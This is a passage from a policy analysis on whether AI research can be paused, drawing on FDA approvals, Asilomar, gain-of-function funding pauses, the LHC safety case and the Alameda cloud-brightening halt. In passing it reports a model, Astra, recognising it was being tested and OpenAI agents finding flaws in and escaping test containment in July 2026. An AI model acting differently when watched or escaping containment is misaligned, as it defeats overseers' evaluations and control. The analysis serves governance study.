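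### Would an FDA for AI work?

Several people have proposed an FDA for AI, including Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who testified to Congress in 2023. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what the agency's system depends on. Carpenter and Ezell call this system approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

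Frontier AI meets some of the conditions. The leading developers are few and known, and their largest training runs need so much computing power that officials could detect them through data centres. Drug companies cooperate with the FDA because they will need its approval for future products, and AI developers would have the same incentive. But cheaper training could multiply the number of developers and make them harder to monitor.

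Defining what the regulator approves is harder for AI models than for drugs. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients apply to the same product. A developer or customer can change a model by training it further or giving it new tools, and earlier results may no longer apply.

The risks of frontier AI are also poorly specified. Drug regulators, like nuclear engineers, can list the likely harms, such as liver damage, and estimate their probability, but AI testers cannot do this and tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Astra often did.

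*When Governments Should Halt Frontier AI Research* argues that regulators can learn. The American drug law of 1906 did not let officials block most medicines before sale. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter AI rules, such as incident reporting, could help regulators learn in a similar way. But the paper concedes that some catastrophes might be hard to recover from, so a government may not have decades to learn.

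This problem affects clinical holds less than approvals for sale, because the FDA can stop a trial for lack of information without estimating any probability. But the same ground would justify stopping almost every frontier AI experiment if it were not defined further. An AI law would have to list what information is enough, such as a successful check that the test is isolated.

Drug trials also differ from AI research in who gets hurt. Most of the harm from a trial falls on participants, who have normally consented and are watched by doctors, whereas an AI agent can attack a computer network whose owners have agreed to nothing. The risk to outsiders strengthens the case for a halt, but it also means that one country's halt gives little protection against a model built elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider international agreement much more important for AI than for medicines.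 They see some grounds for optimism in European drug rules, which were once laxer than American ones but became stricter over time, though many would have expected the reverse. That precedent is only partly reassuring, since an AI developer can endanger people in a country without seeking permission to sell there.

A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf, but a thief can still copy and run an abandoned AI model. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. The July attack showed that testing a model can also be hazardous, which they do not argue. A regulator that required more tests before each approval might therefore increase the danger it was trying to measure.

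Drug trials are hazardous too, so the FDA controls them as well as the sale of finished drugs. It limits the dose, the number of participants and how fast a trial expands. An AI regulator could similarly limit a test's network access and the number of agents, or require the developer to run the test under supervision.

The FDA can use these powers because many people outside the company see its trials, including hospital staff, ethics committees and funders. Even so, it struggles to enforce some of its requirements. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that their makers had committed to 85 further studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later. An AI company can run a dangerous test that only its own staff see, so officials would need inspectors inside the company, or automatic access to its records, to know when to order a hold.

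## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research: two pauses in biology

Congress gave the FDA the power to stop drug trials, but two lines of biological research have paused without any such law. In 1974, scientists working on recombinant DNA asked each other to pause, and in 2014 the US government paused gain-of-function research by withholding funding. The first pause ended within months, and the rules that replaced it were loosened as evidence came in. The second lasted more than three years and resolved much less.

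### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, they cut a gene out of one organism, attached it to a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA) and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene as it multiplied.

The worry about recombinant DNA began with a plan by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) relates that the natural next step was to put DNA from the virus into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in 1971 to object. *E. coli* lives in people, so an escaped bacterium might carry the virus's genes into them. Berg postponed the experiment.

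Three years later Berg chaired a committee that made the request general. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for careful thought before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile work might never happen.

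The pause covered only a short list of experiments and was to last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments to assess the hazards, and called for an international meeting early the next year. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied.

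About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The evidence had barely changed. But the British biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on what became known as biological containment, which means using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This could meet the second half of the exit condition without meeting the first. On the last morning, the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

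### Containment matched to estimated hazard

In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that the strength of containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They wanted the standards to be stricter at first and to change as scientists learned more. Some experiments remained off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

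NIH adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. According to Time's *Doomsday*, putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* needed only P1, while work with animal tumour viruses needed P4.

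Biological containment had three levels. The lowest used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher levels, scientists disabled the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to give NIH data on how well it survived. Each kind of experiment required a particular combination of physical and biological containment.

NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to try to treat two patients abroad. NIH penalised him through his existing grants and, for three years, made it harder for him to get new ones. Companies that took no federal money faced no such penalty. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. The National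 Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines anyway. Talbot, who was an NIH official, and the National Academies both describe industry's compliance as voluntary, which fits better with the failure of the bills.

### The Cambridge moratorium

Some people who lived near the laboratories were not satisfied with the guidelines. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The moratorium covered only the experiments that the guidelines classed as more hazardous, so less hazardous work could continue.

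The council appointed a review board made up of a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a social worker, a community worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead essentially under the NIH guidelines, with a few added restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

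The moratorium gave the people who would bear the risk a choice, through their own council, about rules that NIH had set without them, even though the board ended up close to those rules. The board also had a definite question, a deadline, and detailed federal guidelines to approve or amend. A lay board asked to write containment rules from scratch would probably have needed much longer.

### How experiments loosened the rules

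Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, observes that Asilomar restricted the same experiments that scientists would eventually need to answer their questions about the risks. Strong precaution creates the same circular problem for AI research.

Scientists could gather some evidence about the risks without doing the restricted experiments. At Asilomar, two British scientists presented experiments suggesting that E. coli K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb them. In June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978, the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones.

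NIH itself ran the feared tumour-virus experiment under P4 containment. Its scientists chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily, so even a small hazard should show up. They put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The results, published in *Science* in 1979, were mostly reassuring because the DNA was much less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

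The historian Susan Wright has criticised the choice of experiment. Grist quotes from the transcript of a meeting at which scientists planned the risk tests. One participant said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be politically wrong, and another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also says that some animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. The *Science* papers contradict the claim about publication, but the transcript is still damaging, because a test chosen partly for its likely effect on the public is weaker evidence of safety than one chosen because it is hard to pass.

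Evidence beyond polyoma also supported relaxing the rules. By the time Talbot wrote in 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. The 1978 revision had let anyone propose further changes, which NIH published for comment and an advisory committee debated in public. Through this process, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months.

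### Was the first pause worth its cost?

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on that committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. He thinks the delay was at least partly prudent, since nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. Scientists also earned some public trust by raising the alarm before anyone was hurt. Medical work continued, and within a few years of Asilomar, bacteria were producing insulin.

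The critics can argue that two or three years is a long time to delay a technique that became basic to medicine, and that the delay protected against a danger that never appeared. Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reproduces a speech from an earlier meeting, in 1973, in which Francis Black of Yale said "It behooves us to accept some risk" and warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the effort to control cancer.

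Both sides have a point, but about different decisions. The original pause stopped a short list of experiments for seven months, which is unlikely to have done serious damage. Most of the harm came later, when the rules took another 18 months to change after experts had largely agreed at Falmouth. Walters blames this delay on the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear process for revising them. Had the dangers been real, the same pause would have seemed well worth the delay to research. A halt that proves mistaken may still have been reasonable, since the officials who ordered it may have had no way of knowing that the dangers weren't real.

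### The bird flu experiments and the 2014 funding pause

Gain-of-function research here means research that gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from one person to another.

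An American advisory board recommended that journals leave the methods out of papers on H5N1 influenza, in case somebody copied them, but changed its mind after seeing revised versions, which the journals published in 2012. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the controversy led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. Influenza scientists agreed to it voluntarily, as recombinant DNA scientists had agreed to theirs in 1974, and resumed work in early 2013.

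The next pause followed laboratory accidents. In 2013 two incidents exposed laboratory workers to H5N1, although The Intercept (2022) reports that both counted as low-risk exposures. In the summer of 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have handled live anthrax that they believed was dead, and the agency admitted that it had sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. The 2014 accidents were evidence that even good laboratories can fail to contain pathogens, which makes any pathogen riskier to create, although none of the accidents came from an experiment to make a virus more dangerous.

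On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are serious respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives recent laboratory accidents as the reason. Work under existing government contracts had to stop, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made the pause voluntary for work under existing grants. The pause did not apply to private research.

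Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later counted 21 projects under way when the pause began. NIH exempted ten of them over the next three years, five on influenza and five on MERS. MERS researchers had a particularly good argument for exemption because they needed a version of the virus that would make mice ill in order to test drugs and vaccines. Adapting the virus to mice counted as making it more dangerous to a mammal, so the pause applied to their work.

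BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the government expected to finish its review in 2015. The review finished in December 2017, when Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research* reported the end of the pause.

### The 2017 rules and the 2025 order

Under the rules that replaced the pause, an HHS committee reviewed proposals for research expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. HHS could fund such work only if its benefits justified its risks, no safer method would answer the question equally well, and the researchers could do it safely. This resembles the proportionality test in British courts, except that scientists had to show that the experiment was necessary, instead of the government having to show that the restriction was.

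The committee saw only a handful of proposals in its first five years. Either very little research was dangerous enough to need review, or the funding agencies were not referring every proposal they should have. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because the committee deliberated in private, unlike its 1970s predecessor, which had met in public.

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his officials replaced that policy. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, not just three groups of viruses. It also ended federal support for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to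 five years.

NIH gave grant holders until the end of June 2025 to identify any projects the order might cover. In July it suspended dozens, including some on tuberculosis. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but the deadline passed in September without one. The suspension continued because the order tied it to the policy, not the date. Delay would have ended the British order against Bank Mellat, which needed Parliament's approval to stay in force.

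### Comparing the pauses

| | 1974 letter | Cambridge, 1976–77 | 2014 funding pause | 2025 order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who stopped the work | The scientists | The city council | The US government, as funder | The US government, as funder |
| Scope | Two types of experiment | P3 and P4 work at two universities | Work making three groups of viruses more dangerous | Dangerous work on any infectious agent or toxin |
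| Evidence | A plausible hazard, no known harm | The same | Failures of containment in other research | A claim that oversight was too weak |
| Duration | Seven months | About six months | Three years and two months | No fixed end |
| Exit condition | Hazards evaluated or spread prevented | A review board's report | A new federal policy | A new federal policy |

Supporters of the 2014 pause can point to the size of the possible loss. A flu virus that spreads easily and kills a large share of those it infects could start a pandemic, and the accidents had just shown that containment is unreliable. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* quotes the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calling the decision "really excellent news". The pause was also small by the standards of medical research, since only 11 projects went without an exemption.

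The opposing view is that the government defined the pause's scope badly and then took far too long. Scientific American found many researchers unsure how to proceed. Officials exempted ten of 21 projects, which suggests that the original definition covered much work they did not, on reflection, want to stop. HHS acknowledged in its *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) that gain-of-function studies help public health agencies judge which viruses might cause a pandemic.

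The decision to pause gain-of-function research seems easier to defend than the length of the pause. The value of waiting for more information was limited, because most of the learning took place in meetings and risk models. This was partly unavoidable. Scientists could put polyoma DNA into mice to see whether they fell ill, but they could not ethically release an altered flu virus among people to see whether it spread. When no acceptable experiment can answer the question, a pause that ends only when scientists agree may never end. It was therefore reasonable to wait for a new policy instead, but officials controlled when it arrived and lost little by delaying it.

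NIH's double role as funder and regulator was a problem in both cases. In the 1970s the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH could not properly regulate research it also paid for. Four decades later, NIH was still both funding and regulating H5N1 research. An NIH official told The Intercept that the agency was "cautious about when we use that stick", meaning the threat to end a grant.

### How far the Asilomar analogy holds for AI

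People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves cite Asilomar more often than any other precedent. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, introduced Katja Grace's study, which examined whether the familiar story is true and what it might teach about AI. One of her questions was how easy it had been for scientists to delay their research.

The 1974 pause was fairly easy to observe. The letter that called for it affected only a few kinds of experiment, and a biologist who complied could work on something else for a few months. The field had no products yet. Once it did, attitudes changed, and in 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of the Asilomar conference supported making the remaining mandatory rules voluntary. No AI pause followed the 2023 open letter that called for one. Frontier AI already has products and investors, and a developer that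 pauses may lose customers to one that does not.

A government trying to pause frontier AI research would also lack NIH's means of enforcement. University biologists followed the NIH guidelines partly because they needed the next grant, but frontier developers pay for their own training runs. The closest parallel is with private companies in the 1970s, whose voluntary compliance was the weakest part of the system. Officials would therefore need a statute to enforce a pause.

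Frontier AI research is easier to monitor than recombinant DNA research, because it has few developers, whereas recombinant DNA spread to thousands of laboratories, too many for inspectors to watch. But the AI developers also employ many of the field's experts. At Asilomar, a group called Science for the People complained in a letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their field alone, and the meeting never formally discussed it. The complaint is stronger when the experts have a financial stake in the outcome.

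International agreement on an AI pause would also be harder to reach than agreement among the biologists, who belonged to one profession and reached a rough consensus in four days. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated and which came into force a month later. A pause binding rival AI companies in rival countries would have to be more like the convention.

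The most important difference is technical. Most recombinant DNA experiments used the same bacterium, K-12, so evidence that K-12 was harmless applied to nearly all of them. AI has no equivalent, since test results for one model may not hold for the next. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can also look for flaws in their containment, as OpenAI's did in July. Biologists could weaken K-12 without spoiling the experiment, but a developer testing how well a model can hack has to leave that skill intact.

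Physical containment transfers to AI much better. An AI regulator could set containment levels for tests, as NIH did for experiments, ranging from an ordinary office network to computers with no outside connection. It could assign each test a level based on the model's measured abilities and which safeguards are switched off. Developers with better isolation could then run tests that others could not, so the rules would reward investment in safety as well as forbid some work. The levels would need revising at least as often as NIH's, since three months is a long time in AI, which is a reason for a legislature to leave the details to an agency.

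## A particle collider and a cloud experiment: when experts report negligible risk

When an experiment might destroy the Earth, officials have to rely on experts' reasoning because nobody can run a trial first. By contrast, biologists could test some of their fears about recombinant DNA on mice. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, went ahead after physicists reported that it was safe, despite lawsuits claiming that it might end all life. In 2024 the city of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying salt water into the air, although its own consultants had found little or no risk.

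### The cosmic-ray argument

CERN, the European physics organisation that owns the LHC, collides two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, describes similar fears in 1999, when the RHIC, an American collider on Long Island, was about to start.

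Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, some with more energy than the LHC's protons collide with. From the rate at which these rays arrive and the Earth's area and age, they calculated that the Earth has undergone more than 3 × 10²² such collisions. The LHC's whole programme would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ in its two largest detectors, so the Earth has survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun, whose surface area is 10,000 times the Earth's, has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

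The review notes a weakness in this comparison. Two LHC protons meet head-on with equal energy, so anything they create may be almost at rest, and the Earth's gravity could hold it. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving and might pass straight through the planet. In that case, the Earth's survival would be little evidence that slow black holes are safe.

Ellis and colleagues argued that a microscopic black hole should evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, though no experiment has directly detected this radiation. If it did not evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of such black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect. A stable, neutral black hole would either take billions of years to do any harm or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and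 neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral one. Astronomers can still see these stars. A disaster would therefore require several well-supported ideas to be wrong at once.

In 2003 a panel of independent experts, reporting at CERN's request, had also found no danger. But four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, which had commissioned the review and owned the collider. OpenAI had the same conflict of interest when it tested Astra. Any physicist could check CERN's argument, because the data on cosmic rays and stars are public, whereas a critic would need the model to check OpenAI's results.

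### What the courts asked of the critics

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii in March 2008, relying on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study before any "major Federal action". The judge dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), without deciding whether the LHC was safe. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN, so its contribution was not a major federal action. The judge also refused to apply European documents on the precautionary principle, because they had never become American law. She accepted that the debate concerned people other than physicists, but thought it belonged in politics.

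Wagner appealed and lost. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), he had to show a "credible threat of harm" before a court could hear his claim, and he had shown at most that the experiments might have bad consequences. Winning would not have stopped the collider, because CERN was not a party to the case and American officials could not shut the machine down.

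A German citizen living in Zurich wanted Germany, a CERN member, to press for a partial halt that would limit the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger. Germany's Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint, but its ruling, BVerfG (2010), contains a demanding standard for catastrophic risk. The greater the possible harm to life, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. Science must practically rule out a catastrophe on an apocalyptic scale. If experts discuss a comprehensible way for one to happen, or cannot entirely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and must not take part in the activity itself.

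The person who gives the warning must also explain coherently how the harm could come about and engage with the evidence against it. General distrust of physics is not enough, and neither is a chain of events invented for the occasion that nobody can test independently. The complainant relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The size of the alleged disaster did not excuse this, the court reasoned, because opponents could otherwise stop any research project by devising a warning to fit it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's finding that she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". EU law similarly bars precautions against purely hypothetical risks.

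A warning about frontier AI could meet this standard more easily. The court distinguished the collider from nuclear power, where everyone agreed that radioactive material was deadly and the dispute was over whether engineers could control it. Since July 2026, much the same has been true of AI agents that can hack. Human extinction through AI is more speculative, but experts have published accounts of how it might happen and answered objections to them, so a court could not dismiss it as easily as the atto-quasar. A court would still have to choose a suitable precaution, which need not be a halt.

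### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC. However, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety review, said at a conference that it was less than 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1). This estimate is less reassuring than its size suggests.

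Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical line means "if". Suppose a safety report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Allow a chance of one in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a chance of one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The part of the formula for a sound argument still comes to about one in a billion, but the part for a flawed argument comes to one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's own estimate.

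| Probability of harm in the report | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | About 1 in a million |

Once the report's estimate is far below one in a million, lowering it further makes almost no difference.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The safety argument for RHIC also had a gap. People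 can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. RHIC had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this.

The correction can change the decision. Suppose a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, roughly the world's population at the time, a government values each life at $10 million, and never running the LHC would waste its construction cost of $5.84 billion. If we ignore future generations and the value of the physics, the break-even probability of disaster is about one in 11 million. On these assumptions, CERN should run the collider if the probability is one in a billion but not if it is one in a million.

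But this result depends on the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what that chance is. If it is below about one in 11,000, instead of one in a thousand, the LHC should run after all. There is some reason to think it is low, because a mistake in a safety argument does not usually make the thing itself dangerous. When the two researchers repaired the RHIC argument, their new upper limit on the risk was lower than the old one.

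Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than getting a lower risk estimate from the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total probability in the example falls to about two in a billion. The safety case for the LHC had this structure, since the evidence from dense stars matters only if the arguments about evaporation and charge fail. Ord and colleagues praised it for this but did not think it should end the assessment. They recommended that one team assess the risk as objectively as possible while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work.

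### Would this stop every experiment?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is completely safe, so the formula might seem to forbid that too. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous and the two risks cancel out. This reply is less effective for colliders, because critics had described a way for the LHC to do harm and nobody had an equally definite story about a catastrophe from leaving it switched off.

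Officials therefore need a way to decide which warnings deserve an investigation, and the German court's demand for a coherent, testable explanation is a reasonable standard. Without such a standard, a government following maximin would have to forbid even harmless experiments whenever somebody could imagine a fatal outcome.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is improbable. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is correct, but those probabilities are experts' judgements, and a claimed 10 per cent could be much too high. The paper accepts that such estimates are imprecise and contested, but argues that a decision-maker who must choose has nothing better to go on.

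For AI, the formula is most useful when a developer claims that a danger is negligible. OpenAI's case for restarting its cyber tests on 7 July 2026 was flawed, and a flaw was likely to lead to an escape because agents could find new escape routes. Officials could have recognised that likelihood in advance, whereas nobody could estimate how dangerous a flaw in the collider argument would be. Officials could reasonably have asked for a second layer of isolation that did not share the weaknesses of the first.

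### The salt spray in Alameda

Marine cloud brightening is a proposal to cool the planet by adding fine salt particles to low clouds over the ocean so that the clouds reflect more sunlight. Researchers at the University of Washington wanted to start by measuring how a plume of these particles spreads and changes. They set up a machine similar to a snow maker on the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum, and planned to take measurements between 10 and 200 metres from its nozzles. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists foundations and private individuals among the project's funders.

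Farallon Strategies' *Assessment of Approval Processes for Small-Scale Atmospheric Sea Salt Process Studies* (2024), which the university had requested, concluded that the researchers needed no new permits. The spray would stay below the 100 tons a year at which federal air rules require a permit, and California's water regulator did not class salt as a pollutant. For city approval, the consultants relied on the museum's existing permits and a letter from the museum saying that the work fell within its agreement with Alameda. They advised teams planning future studies to consult local authorities beforehand.

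The team also had to notify the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency. It filed NOAA's *Initial Report on Weather Modification Activities* on 22 March 2024, four days before spraying began. The form asks for ten days' notice, with some exceptions. The filing includes a review by scientists the team had chosen. They had no concerns about releasing sea salt, but one asked whether there was local resistance, "whether founded or unfounded", over matters such as air quality.

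Researchers sprayed on six days between 26 March and 5 April, for less than three minutes at a time. The city learned of it from the news. The City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024) explains that officials ordered the spraying stopped because it violated the museum's lease, and that they had no indication of a threat to health or the environment. The city hired consultants to check. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that the consultants found "little to no risk in the community or to wildlife" and no potential effect on local weather or climate. The consultants also expected no breach of the rules protecting the least tern, a seabird that nests nearby.

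The council met on 4 June and, after midnight, voted unanimously against letting the test resume. According to the City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024), the council objected that the researchers had not notified the city and the public or approached regional regulators, wanted more analysis of the health effects, and was concerned that the site was close to the public, especially young people. Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft said she needed "clear and convincing evidence of what's being done". In American law, "clear and convincing" is a standard of proof well above "more likely than not", and she applied it to the researchers.

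City staff had offered the council less intrusive measures, including air monitors, written confirmation from regulators and limits on hours. These would have addressed most of the health concerns, so a total ban would have been hard to defend under the British proportionality test. But the measures would not have addressed the complaint about secrecy. Councilmember Malia Vella argued that approving the experiment afterwards would reward the researchers for not disclosing it.

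This is a good reason to penalise the researchers, but it is not evidence that salt water is harmful. A regulator with more powers could have fined them for failing to give notice and then judged the test on its risks. Alameda acted as a landlord, so it could only consent or refuse. An AI law should separate penalties for concealment from decisions about risk, because concealing a safe test calls for a different response from openly proposing a dangerous one.

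### Objections to the technology

Many of the people who spoke at the meeting were opposing geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) on a much larger scale than the test. Nikki Reich of the Center for International Environmental Law argued that nobody can test its effects at full scale or undo them afterwards. According to E&E News' *Geoengineering faces a local vote with global consequences*, the test faced objections like those to an earlier project, whose opponents feared shifting weather patterns and a jump in temperature if spraying ever stopped abruptly. In *City of Alameda puts a stop*, Hughes and Rangani (2024), who campaign against geoengineering, also criticise the lack of public notice.

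Three minutes of salt spray could not have caused any of the climatic harms. This phase could only measure a plume near the ship, although *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment* (Begert, 2024) describes the project as an experiment "to alter the climate".

Opponents can still argue that small tests make later, larger ones harder to refuse, because researchers gain money, equipment and precedents. One of the team's reviewers had wondered whether the emphasis on cloud brightening was "a deliberate effort at building a permissions structure for such experiments". This is a fair concern when each step commits a government to the next. The Alameda test did not commit a government to a larger one, which would have needed its own review, and the early results might have strengthened opponents' arguments by showing that the technique works badly.

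The halt also meant losing knowledge that had little to do with geoengineering. Pollution particles already brighten clouds, offsetting somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent of the warming effect of greenhouse gases. Because scientists don't know the figure more precisely, they can't tell how fast the planet would warm without the particles. The six days of spraying were the first phase of a longer programme meant to reduce this uncertainty. The loss was probably modest, because reviewers questioned how well results from an urban shoreline would apply to the open ocean, and the team was already looking for other ways to continue. The public also lost a chance to watch the research at a museum.

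In AI, the experiment is harder to separate from the technology. Salt spray disperses within hours, but a training run leaves behind a model that its developer can use or a thief can steal. An objection to what a more capable model would do is therefore also an objection to training it. A well-isolated test of an existing model is more like the Alameda spray. Stopping such a test out of opposition to AI in general would mainly deprive the public of information about the model.

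### Who should decide

If the collider's critics had been right, everyone on Earth would have died, yet only CERN's 20 member states had a vote. The Hawaiian judge referred the critics to the political process in the United States, which had no vote at CERN. The German court left open whether Germany's duty to protect life applies when the danger comes from an international organisation. Asking everyone for consent would have been impossible, and requiring it would have given each person a veto. An independent review is more practical, and it is most useful before governments commit their money, but CERN's independent panel reported in 2003, six years after the United States had agreed to help build the collider.

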